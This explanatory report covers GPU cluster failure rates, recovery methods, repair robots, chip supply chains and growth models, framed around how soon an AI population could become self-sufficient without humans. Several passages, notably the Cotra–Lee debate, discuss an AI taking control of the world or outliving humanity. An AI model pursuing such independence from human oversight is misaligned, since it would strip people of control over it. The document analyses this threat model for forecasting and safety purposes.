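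### How often a processor fails

One failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs works out as:

18 minutes × 100,000 = 1.8 million minutes ≈ 3.4 years

The cluster averages one failure per GPU about every 3.4 years. This interval can be shorter than a processor's usual service life of five to seven years because software bugs and bad cables also count as failures, and many GPUs work normally after a restart.

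The 18-minute estimate may be too pessimistic. Meta's training job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, a 100,000-GPU cluster has 12,500 servers and would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their estimate matches an older projection, quoted in *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), of one failure every 0.23 hours for a job with 131,072 GPUs. Both work out to one failure per GPU every 3.4 years.

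Other clusters have different failure rates. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the software company Lablup, reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs. It also cites Meta's figure of 419 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher rate for clusters of 1,024 GPUs. The last two columns of the table below convert each figure to a common scale.

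| Cluster | Reported rate | GPU-years per failure | Interval for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 GPUs | One every 7.9 hours | 0.9 | 5 minutes |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 3.4 | 18 minutes |
| 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | 4.5 | 23 minutes |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 5.8 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 9.5 | 50 minutes |

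Operators define failures differently, so part of this tenfold range comes from how they count. With a failure every 50 minutes, even a full 10-minute restart would leave 80% of the time for useful work.

Newer processors are not always more reliable. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which H100 GPUs had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as older A100s, possibly because the H100s had more than twice as much memory.

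### Restarting one group at a time

Meta's new method divides the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs. Each group, or replica, holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its share of the data. The groups add their gradients together after every step. When a GPU fails, only its group has to restart, and the other 11 soon resume training.

The groups wait 60 seconds for the missing GPU before they treat it as failed. Each healthy group then checks whether all its GPUs finished the last exchange of gradients, and repeats the step if they did not. Meanwhile, the damaged group takes a standby GPU, restarts its programs and reconnects.

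By then the damaged group is several steps behind. Computers that keep copies of a database have the same problem, and usually a copy that falls behind has to redo everything it missed while the others slow down or wait. Training allows a shortcut. Suppose that three groups are about to start step 100 and a fourth has only reached step 96. The fourth group copies the weights that the others had at the end of step 99, straight from their memory. While it does so, the others work through step 100. At the end of the step they contribute their gradients g<sub>1</sub>, g<sub>2</sub> and g<sub>3</sub>, and the fourth group contributes zero. In its simplest form, the update is:

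w<sub>100</sub> = w<sub>99</sub> − η(g<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub> + g<sub>3</sub> + 0)

Here w stands for the weights and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each change. All four groups start from the same w<sub>99</sub> and subtract the same sum, so they all end with the same w<sub>100</sub>. The fourth group has caught up without repeating any of the work it missed. This works only if the group can copy the weights in less time than a step takes, which it usually can.

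To test the method, the engineers shut down one of the 12 groups on purpose. A full repair still took 10 minutes. By their reckoning, the whole cluster would stand still for only three of those minutes and would run with 11 groups for the other seven. With a failure every 18 minutes, the share of useful time becomes:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

Their published formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, evidently a misprint, because only 11/12 gives 80%.

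The three-minute figure is partly a forecast. In the test, the cluster stalled for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the group rejoined. A software bug caused 45 seconds of the total delay. Another 45 seconds came from a system that prevents sudden changes in power use, which can occur when 98,000 GPUs stop together. The engineers found remedies for both problems but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured delays, useful time would be about 72%.

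The model also learns from less data in steps where a group is missing. To check whether this does harm, the team trained smaller models on 256 GPUs. Some runs lost three groups at once for 4,000 steps. Their progress fluctuated more than usual, but the finished models were about as good as those from uninterrupted runs. Nobody has made the same comparison on 100,000 GPUs, where a single full run is extremely expensive.

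### What breaks

Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions from the job on 32,000 GPUs. They class 78% of them as hardware-related.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU calculations | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
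| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| All other causes | 20 | 2.9% |

Meta's software handled most of these faults automatically. Its diagnostic program collects data from every GPU and works out which one the others are waiting for. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 faults, the program identified the right server in 97.8% of cases, although the test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs each.

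Silent data corruption is much harder to find. A faulty chip gives a wrong result without raising an error, so the job carries on. Engineers traced all 37 interruptions caused by silent data corruption to seven of about 4,000 servers, but the investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring weights in a two-trillion-weight model suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the server that had held those weights and tested it.

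The figure of 37 includes calculations that produced an invalid number, which a program can easily detect, but it leaves out undetected corruption. Such corruption can spread because the groups add their gradients together, so one wrong number can enter every copy of the model. Exact copying protects an AI against losing its memory, but a checkpoint saved after such an error would also preserve the damage.

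Meta now looks for unreliable servers by having them repeat the same short training job. Engineers turn off every feature that could make two runs differ, then compare the results. If the results do not match, the server is faulty.

In Lablup's cluster, too, a few machines caused much of the trouble. Operators sometimes barred a server from large jobs, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. Some of them still worked but had become slow. A slow server delays all the others because every GPU must finish a step before the next one can begin.

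### Restarting the software or repairing the machine

Many failures leave the hardware usable, though Kim and colleagues quote two very different estimates of how many. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, operators resolved 22.7% of failures by restarting on the same hardware. A study of 256 GPUs estimated that a restart could resolve 73%. The share probably depends on the cluster and how its operators respond.

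Some of the remaining failures also do not need a technician. Nvidia's GPUs report faults with numbered codes, and Lablup lists the remedy for each. If a GPU tries to use an invalid part of its memory, only the program needs to be restarted. Errors in the links between GPUs require a GPU reset, and a GPU that its server no longer detects requires a reboot. Software can send all these commands. Ten of the 17 failures in the cluster had a code with a remedy of this kind. But a reset does not repair a worn part, and if the fault keeps returning, somebody has to remove the GPU.

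Automatic restarts also have limits. Lablup examined 12 cases in which software kept restarting a failed job, usually every 11 minutes. The job ended up running again in four of them (33.3%), compared with 12.5% of cases when people handled the recovery. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours without. The sample is small, and people may have had the harder cases.

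Recovery can be very fast when the hardware still works. Kim and colleagues built a system that keeps the model in GPU memory while the training program restarts, with a second program ready to take over. On up to 72 GPUs, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint-based systems. One of those older systems took 88 seconds to recover on 64 GPUs, including 53 seconds to repeat lost work.

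A model that has finished training is easier to recover after a chip fails because its weights no longer change. Li and colleagues at Huawei developed a method that lets such a model keep running without the failed chip. The method moves users' requests to working chips and recalculates the lost internal state from the text so far, which the system keeps in ordinary memory. In a test on DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, running on 80 chips, this took 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart.

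The failed chip may also have held some of the model's experts, which are blocks of weights that the model uses for only some of its work. If other chips hold duplicates, the system sends the work to them. If not, it can reload the missing weights from disk or run without them. DeepSeek V3 lost little accuracy when it ran without one in 32 of its experts. The method covers only the failure of a single chip, and each failure leaves the system with less hardware.

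### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

An engineer can make a whole system more reliable than its components by adding redundancy. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in the 1950s, when computers used vacuum tubes that often failed. One of his methods runs the same calculation on three machines and takes the majority answer. If each machine is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability:

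q = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 1%, q is about 0.03%, so three times the hardware makes errors about 34 times rarer. But the component that takes the vote can fail too. If it gives the opposite answer with probability ε, the final result is wrong with probability:

p′ = (1 − q)ε + q(1 − ε) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q

If a long calculation repeats this vote at every stage and ε is 1%, the error rate settles at about 1.03%. The scheme fails if the voters are too unreliable. When p = 1/2, the signal is no better than a coin toss. Voting moves the error rate away from that point only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, which requires ε to be below 1/6.

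The result is still never more reliable than the last voter. Von Neumann got around this by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires and reading the bundle as a whole, so a few wrong wires did not matter. He showed that if the basic components fail rarely enough, adding wires can make the chance of a wrong result as small as the designer likes, although in his examples a single signal needed thousands of wires.

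Modern clusters need far less redundancy because most of their faults are easy to detect. Suppose a computer stores two numbers, a and b, and their sum. If it loses a, it can recover a by subtracting b from the sum. One extra number therefore protects two others, whereas copying both would take two extra numbers. Kim and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this idea to protect model data in GPU memory. For a model that takes up 14.1 gigabytes on each GPU, protecting against the loss of 16 blocks of data in each memory chip takes about 0.25 gigabytes, or less than 2% extra. Protecting against two larger faults at once takes about 7%.

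This works only if the computer can identify which number it has lost. If the value of *a* has silently changed, the sum no longer matches, but the mismatch doesn't show which of the three numbers is wrong. To correct silent errors, the computer may have to do the whole calculation three times, as in von Neumann's scheme. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, that would leave a third of the computing power for useful work.

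Von Neumann's components made random errors but kept working, while real processors also wear out. Suppose that a processor fails at a constant rate λ, so that its average life is 1/λ. Three processors can outvote one faulty one only while at least two still work, and the average life of the trio is:

∫ (3e<sup>−2λt</sup> − 2e<sup>−3λt</sup>) dt = 3/(2λ) − 2/(3λ) = 5/(6λ)

If one processor lasts six years on average, a group of three that votes on each answer lasts only five years on average. Voting makes the answers more reliable in the short run, but without repairs it shortens the machine's life.

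A system that needs only one working processor lasts longer, but each extra processor adds less time than the one before. The system's average life is 6 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) years if n processors run from the start. Three processors would last 11 years on average. Reaching an average of 80 years would take about 350,000 processors, or about 13 if the owner ran one at a time and replaced each when it failed.

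Switched-off spares could let the AI go for decades without a technician, if they did not decay in storage. Software could turn on a new processor whenever one failed. The owner would have to buy about 13 times as many processors at the start, as well as spare power supplies, cooling pumps and cables. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, consider it impractical to have even one spare for every network link in a GPU cluster, because of the cost and energy.

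### Who fits the new part

By a rough calculation, technicians on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about eight repairs a day if failures came every 50 minutes and restarts resolved 73% of them. They would have about 62 a day if failures came every 18 minutes and restarts resolved only 22.7%. If nobody made these repairs and each one left undone put a server out of use for good, the cluster would lose half its servers in about three years in the first case and in less than five months in the second. The second estimate is surely too pessimistic, because resets and reboots would bring many of those servers back.

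Hong and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, report that technicians in most data centres do repairs by hand. An ordinary repair takes days, and an urgent one takes hours. They want robots to cut this to minutes, and they describe progress towards that goal in five levels, which they adapted from a scale for self-driving cars:

- **Level 0:** technicians do everything by hand.
- **Level 1:** technicians operate machines that help them.
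- **Level 2:** robots do particular tasks under human supervision or remote control.
- **Level 3:** robots complete whole tasks with little supervision.
- **Level 4:** robots do every repair without supervision.

At level 4, nobody would have to enter the computer halls, and designers could pack the machines more tightly. In 2024, Hong and colleagues thought this was many years away. They were still working on the robots needed for levels 1 and 2, though they expected later levels to be easier.

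Their prototypes repair network connections, not GPUs. Many network cables end in a transceiver, a plug-in device that converts between electrical signals and light. When a link fails, a technician usually unplugs the transceiver, waits a few seconds and plugs it back in, which works surprisingly often. If that fails, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the cable, then replaces the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch, until the link works.

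One Microsoft robot uses cameras to find the right transceiver. Its narrow gripper slides between the surrounding cables, moves them gently apart and pulls the transceiver out. Another robot separates the transceiver from its cable, inspects and cleans both, and reconnects them. It can inspect an eight-fibre cable in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the two robots complete a cleaning in a few minutes.

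The robots worked only within a single rack and could not lay new cables. A technician had to step in when a part failed inspection after cleaning. The greatest difficulties were the dense cabling and the variety of parts, since a large data centre may use dozens of transceiver designs. Careless movements can also cause new faults, because a cable may briefly lose data when somebody pushes it aside. Hong and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to make parts that robots can grip more easily. They also want to keep today's technicians from simply becoming robot technicians.

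Meta has since begun testing robots in working data centres, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers. Since June 2025, Meta has tested a pair of two-armed robots from Watney Robotics on network cables in Altoona, Iowa. It is testing an arm from Kinova to switch servers off and on, and robots from ABB to unplug parts and plug them back in at a site in Ohio.

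One worker told WIRED that a successful cable robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some jobs. So far, the Watney machines are slower than people and need supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot yet handle the complicated cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution."

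Factory tests with GB300 hardware suggest how hard cabling is for robots. According to ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* ("Machines that make machines"), Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn trained robots to assemble the trays on which they test these systems. Each tray needs four cables, and the robots connected a cable correctly in 90% to 95% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, a robot would get all four right only 66% to 81% of the time. Each cable took about 40 seconds, so all four took about 160 seconds, compared with a target of 72. The robots also fitted a power bar correctly more than 95% of the time, but the companies wanted 99.5%. Repairs in a crowded data centre are likely to be harder, because the robot has to work around equipment that is still running.

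Robots already in routine use at data centres do simpler work. In *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, Jacobs describes a site in Utah where four-legged robots look for overheating equipment and alert the staff, who make the repairs. Meta uses robots to move heavy racks and track inventory at several of its sites. Some of these robots have trouble with corners and cables, and workers have to move some machines between buildings by hand. According to TechRepublic, Meta says it needs more skilled workers and has started programmes to train thousands of electricians, mechanics and plumbers a year.

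## An industry that makes its own chips and robots

Even a data centre where robots did every repair would run out of spare parts if people stopped making them. To outlast its hardware without human help, an AI would need machines to run the chip factories, mines and power stations too.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter, *Planned Obsolescence*, at the start of 2026 as one that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Her definition covers the software, the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that maintain that industry. At first such a population might grow by making its programs more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build new data centres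 and power stations.

Self-sufficiency depends on which machines have been built and put to work, as well as on what AI can do. A system that could run a power station through robots would still fail Cotra's test if people did the work and few such robots existed. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. She also thinks an AI could take control of the world while people still did some of its physical work. But an AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop working.

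### The parts a lunar factory could not make

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the study's proceedings, proposes starting with a 100-ton "seed". Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the seed spreading out into a disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. Robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and other machines would make parts and assemble them. After a year of setup, the seed would produce its own weight in machinery every year. If each seed made one copy a year, there would be 512 seeds ten years after the landing. The designers chose the one-year copying time as a trial value rather than deriving it.

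Whether such a factory can copy itself depends on its closure, the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. It also has to supply its own energy and control its own work. Freitas and Zachary cite studies of other space factories that could reach 90% to 96% closure. The rest would have to come from Earth. Engineers called these "vitamin parts", which are light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

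The last few per cent matter because the need for imports grows as fast as the factory does. With 95% closure by weight, each new 100-ton seed needs 5 tons from Earth, so going from 512 seeds to 1,024 would take 2,560 tons of imports. If Earth could send only 500 tons a year, the Moon would gain 100 seeds a year, whether it already had 500 or 50,000. Growth would no longer be exponential, and it would end if the shipments stopped. Weight can also be a misleading measure, because computer chips might make up a tiny fraction of the factory's weight, yet nothing would work without them.

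Freitas and Zachary calculated how much soil full closure would require. If an element makes up a share O of the finished machinery and a share I of the soil, and the chemical plant recovers a share E of it, then the soil needed for each kilogram of machinery is:

R = O / (E × I)

For example, if an element makes up 1% of the machinery but only 0.1% of the soil, and the plant recovers 93% of it, then R is about 11 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The plant can extract all the elements from the same soil, so the total it needs is the highest R of any element. A factory built from only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms, and one using all 84 elements in the designers' list for US industry would need 2,984. Reaching 90% closure would take only 2 to 14 kilograms. Designers could therefore come much closer to self-sufficiency by avoiding rare elements, or dig far less by importing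 them.

Parts raise a similar problem, because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory begins with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, 0.9 further kinds. The list grows to:

1,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,000

If making each kind of machine required new kinds of machines, the list would never end. Freitas and Zachary point out that industry on Earth as a whole must have closure, meaning it can make all the machines it needs, since the machines that make all other machines are themselves machines. They did not know how small a self-sufficient industry could be.

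### Where a replacement processor comes from

One company makes a silicon wafer from purified quartz. Another company's chip factory prints a processor's circuits on the wafer, and a separate factory packages the processor with memory chips before a technician fits it in a data centre. Every stage needs electricity, chemicals, machinery and transport. One of the hardest stages to reproduce is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print the circuits.

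The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print with it. Inside each machine, mirrors direct the light through about eleven reflections. According to the newsletter writer Winston, each mirror returns at most 70% of the light, so the share that reaches the wafer is no more than:

0.7<sup>11</sup> ≈ 2%

ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and Winston reports that only one qualified company makes each of the hardest parts. Penn writes in *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country* that an ASML machine has about 100,000 parts and travels in roughly 40 freight containers. *Supply chain geometry* adds that installing one takes 250 engineers six months, or 125 person-years of skilled work. It traces the critical parts to an optics company and a laser maker in southern Germany and a site in San Diego.

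An AI would need few lithography machines just to replace worn-out processors. One current model costs about $180 million and prints 195 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. If each wafer must pass through 20 times and yields 30 large processors, the machine can print about 290 processors an hour. A cluster of 100,000 processors that each last six years needs about 16,700 replacements a year, or less than three days of the machine's time. This estimate ignores faulty chips, memory and the hundreds of other manufacturing steps. The hard part is keeping the whole supply chain working, including the companies that make the machine's parts.

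Expanding the chain is harder than maintaining it. ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025. According to *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026), the company aims for more than 60 in 2026 and about 80 in 2027. At that pace, yearly deliveries would double in about 2.7 years, whereas doubling every year would mean 192 machines in 2027. These plans depend on customer orders as well as ASML's capacity, so they do not set an upper limit on how many machines it could build.

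New designs also take years to reach the factory floor. Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV* dates the first delivery of ASML's latest EUV machines to late 2023, but Intel began using them for high-volume production of some processors only in 2026, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). The machines can cost up to $400 million each, as Ars Technica reports in *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

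Machines and manuals may not be enough to run a chip factory. In a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this knowledge may never have been written down.

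An AI could reduce its dependence on the most advanced machines by using older kinds of chip, which factories can print without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. It would need more chips and more electricity for the same work. Older chip factories also rely on specialized suppliers and experienced staff, so the AI would still lack some of what it needs to make its own chips, though less than it would for advanced ones.

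### How fast a fully automated economy could grow

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that if machines could do every job in this chain and in the rest of industry, physical output could double about once a year, compared with once every few decades now. Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, which funds work on risks from AI, among other causes.

He used input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, include electricity and ore. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 prediction of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was right to within a couple of per cent. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017.

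Von Neumann showed how to use such tables to calculate the fastest growth an economy could sustain if it used all its output to expand. At that rate, every industry grows equally fast, in proportions that avoid shortages and waste.

A made-up economy with two industries, energy and machine-building, shows the method. One machine in a power plant produces 4 units of energy a year. Three machines in a factory make 4 new machines a year, and each new machine takes 2 units of energy to build. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. With 100 machines, the best division is:

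| | Power plants | Machine factories |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in use | 40 | 60 |
| Output per year | 160 units of energy | 80 machines |

The factories use exactly the energy that the power plants produce. Of the 80 new machines, 10 replace worn-out ones and 70 are extra, so the economy grows at a rate of 70% a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is:

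ln 2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.99 years

Any other division gives slower growth. With 50 machines in each industry, for instance, the factories could make only 67 new machines a year, and a third of the energy would go to waste.

For 402 industries the same balance becomes a set of equations, which mathematicians write as:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. For each unit of output, A gives the supplies needed, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the buildings and equipment in use. A computer finds the growth rate g and the proportions in x that balance all the equations.

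Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. If people took four-fifths of the machines in the example, 16 would remain each year. Ten would replace worn-out machines and six would add to the stock, which at that rate of growth would take more than 11 years to double. Binder argues that investing much more would be pointless at present because nobody would be available to work in the new factories. Robots would remove that limit because factories could build them to do the work.

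The one-year doubling time is not very sensitive to several of his assumptions. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips makes little difference, because they account for a small share of total output. With construction delays included, the doubling time is still well under two years. If people consumed half of the output, output would double every 20 months.

The economy could not reach this pace immediately. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* explains that the United States now makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and raw metal, to grow as fast as possible. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time and two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

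### What the calculation assumes

Above all, Binder assumes that AI can already do all the cognitive work that people do, at a competitive cost. He does not predict when AI will reach this point, and he writes that current systems are not close. He expects such an AI to be able to do physical work too. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and more recently to perform surgery. A machine with a competent operator can therefore do skilled work, and AI could take the operator's place. Binder adds that a $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would save its purchase price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it worked day and night.

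Remote surgery shows that machines can do some delicate jobs, but it does not fully support this argument, because the surgeon's team prepares the patient and the equipment, and technicians maintain the robot. The six-week calculation also assumes that the robot can do the whole job without long interruptions for repair.

Binder argues that production could grow rapidly even if some jobs still required people. If people had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. By then, he thinks, AI would probably have learned to do the remaining tasks. This is a good argument, provided that people can learn those jobs and move to where the work is. But it does not show that AI would be self-sufficient, because as long as some tasks required people, the industry would stop if they refused to do them, even after it had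 grown twentyfold.

Industry averages can also hide a bottleneck. Chips may make up a small share of the total cost but still be as indispensable as the lunar factory's vitamin parts. More spending would help only if suppliers such as ASML could build more machines quickly enough. An EA Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

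Binder calculates that if output doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival. That ratio would last as long as both grew at the same rate, and the leader could use the extra output to build weapons. One country's advantage over another would become an advantage of AI over people only if the AI, rather than the country's government or citizens, controlled the machines.

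### Faster methods and the need for energy

Binder considers one year a conservative figure, because the 2017 methods suit factories with expensive human workers. His later estimate is four to eight months, based only on existing or past methods that would suit cheap robot labour.

Some savings are simple. Robots need no offices, and driverless vehicles need no cabs. AI managers could also bring average factories closer to the standard of the best. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machinery, and reversing that trend would bring other savings. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per ton of steel. If robot labour were cheap, the older kind of mill could reproduce itself faster.

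A fast-growing economy would also do better with machines that are easier to build but wear out sooner. Suppose the machines in the two-industry example took half as much energy and factory time to build, but wore out three times as fast. An economy with 100 machines would then make 160 a year and lose 30. Its annual growth rate would rise from 70% to 130%, and its doubling time would fall from a year to about six months. Building machines to last for decades would waste effort, because most of their working life would come when they were a negligible part of a much larger economy.

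Energy would then become the tightest limit. Power stations need a great deal of equipment, and they have to produce enough energy to build their own replacements before they can support any growth. With the faster methods, the economy could double in about seven months on fossil fuels, or about 17 months on today's solar panels. Even with free energy, doubling would take between five and six months, because steel and machine tools would limit growth.

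Binder also sketched a solar power system that would take far less energy to build. Its thin panels would last one year instead of 25. In about ten days, they could generate as much energy as it took to build them, their batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. With factories and delivery times included, the energy supply would double every ten days to a month. This is much more speculative than the calculation from existing industries. It relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder thinks that chips, robots and other complex products might then limit how fast the rest of the economy grows.

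### From human workers to robot factories

Binder's model begins when machines can do everything, but people would probably still do much of the physical work when AI first became very capable. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the change into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and earpieces so that it could watch and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double the output of the average worker, that better organization would triple the output of firms, and that people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten.

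In the second stage, robots replace the workers in factories, including those that make more robots. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tried two ways of estimating how fast it could double without human labour. The first compares the value of what factories produce with what the factories cost. In 2022, American manufacturers produced goods worth about half the value of their buildings and equipment, so they would need roughly two years to produce goods worth as much as those buildings and equipment. Running the factories day and night and managing them better could cut this to a year or less.

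Their second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did the work of six employees, each paid $40,000 a year, would take five months. However, building new factories that quickly would be very expensive. Allowing for this brings the estimate back to one to two years, or perhaps less if AI also took over the office work involved in making robots. Both methods use today's prices, which would change if robots did most of the work.

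Growth could speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. From the history of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If it took three doublings each time and the first doubling took a year, the total time would be:

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 years

In this calculation, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, but energy, materials or some slower part of production would limit growth long before then. The result shows how strongly the forecast depends on costs continuing to fall as they did in industries run by people.

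The third stage would use atomic-scale machines. Since small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones, Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate a limit on how fast these machines could reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. This shows that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but neither animal can make a computer chip. Davidson and Hadshar call their work rough and are less confident in its conclusions than usual.

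Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes how this growth could feed back into AI. Robots would build chip factories, and the additional chips would train better AI, which would design better robots. But the first stage gives AI no independence, because it raises output by making people more productive, and those people could still stop working.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee have debated how soon AI could do without those people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee thinks the chance of it within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

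Lee's main reason is that robots have repeatedly spread more slowly than people expected. Six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at an American university. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company behind them has since grown a great deal, but most places still have no delivery robots. Waymo, the self-driving car company, took many years to get from software that handled 99% of situations to a working taxi service, and it will need more years to replace most taxi drivers.

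Lee argues that the human hand is still better than any robot's. It has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. He worries even more about durability. A person can work for decades and heal from a cut finger, but a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week.

Cotra replies that the main weakness of today's robots is probably their brains. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and better AI could make those bodies far more useful. If production doubled every year, she asks, why not extrapolate it, as people do for solar panels? Starting from 10,000 robots in the first year, the running total would be:

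| Years of production | Robots made in total |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1.3 million |
| 10 | 10 million |
| 14 | 160 million |
| 17 | 1.3 billion |

The answer therefore depends on how many robots an AI population needs. Such growth would supply the millions Cotra speaks of within her ten years, but the 100 million to a billion Lee speaks of would take 14 to 17 years. Lee would add that the table counts every robot made, including those that no longer work. If each robot lasted only a week, factories making 10 million a year would keep only about 190,000 in service.

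Some of Lee's argument concerns profit, which would matter less to an AI with no people to compete against. A sidewalk robot can fail as a business because a human courier costs less. But durability would still matter if no people were left. During its working life, each robot must contribute more than enough labour to replace itself, including its share of the mining, transport and factory work, or the robot population will shrink.

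Cotra has two answers to the problem of tacit knowledge raised by the story of the abandoned chip factories. Companies could train AI on the work of experts before it had to operate without them, and companies have a reason to do this because chips are scarce. An AI might also learn as people do, by reading textbooks and improving through trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing staff with AI would make existing factories much faster. Cotra argues that it would make new factories easier to build, and Lee agrees that companies will push for automation where it removes a bottleneck.

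Both also accept that many jobs lie far from the chip factory. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, Lee says, someone there must be able to do the last 1% of the work that the machines cannot. He expects companies to keep pairing specialized robots with people, because that is usually cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned to write essays, hold conversations and program computers together. She adds that AI might bypass today's robots by inventing small, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

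The evidence does not settle the disagreement. Rich AI companies have strong reasons to automate their data centres, yet their repair robots still struggle with cables, which supports Lee. But Cotra's view depends on much better AI than those robots have had so far, so their failures are only weak evidence against it. An earlier attempt at a full assessment, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive alone and concludes that complete independence could take more than a century. It offers little help because its difficulty ratings came from chatbots, not from engineers or experiments.

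The two debaters largely agree on what to watch. Lee would move towards an earlier date if robot hands, costs and reliability improved rapidly, and he would also take notice if factories made huge numbers of cheap, durable robots with poor hands. Cotra would move towards a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She would also like somebody to map the whole chain and count the people AI depends on.

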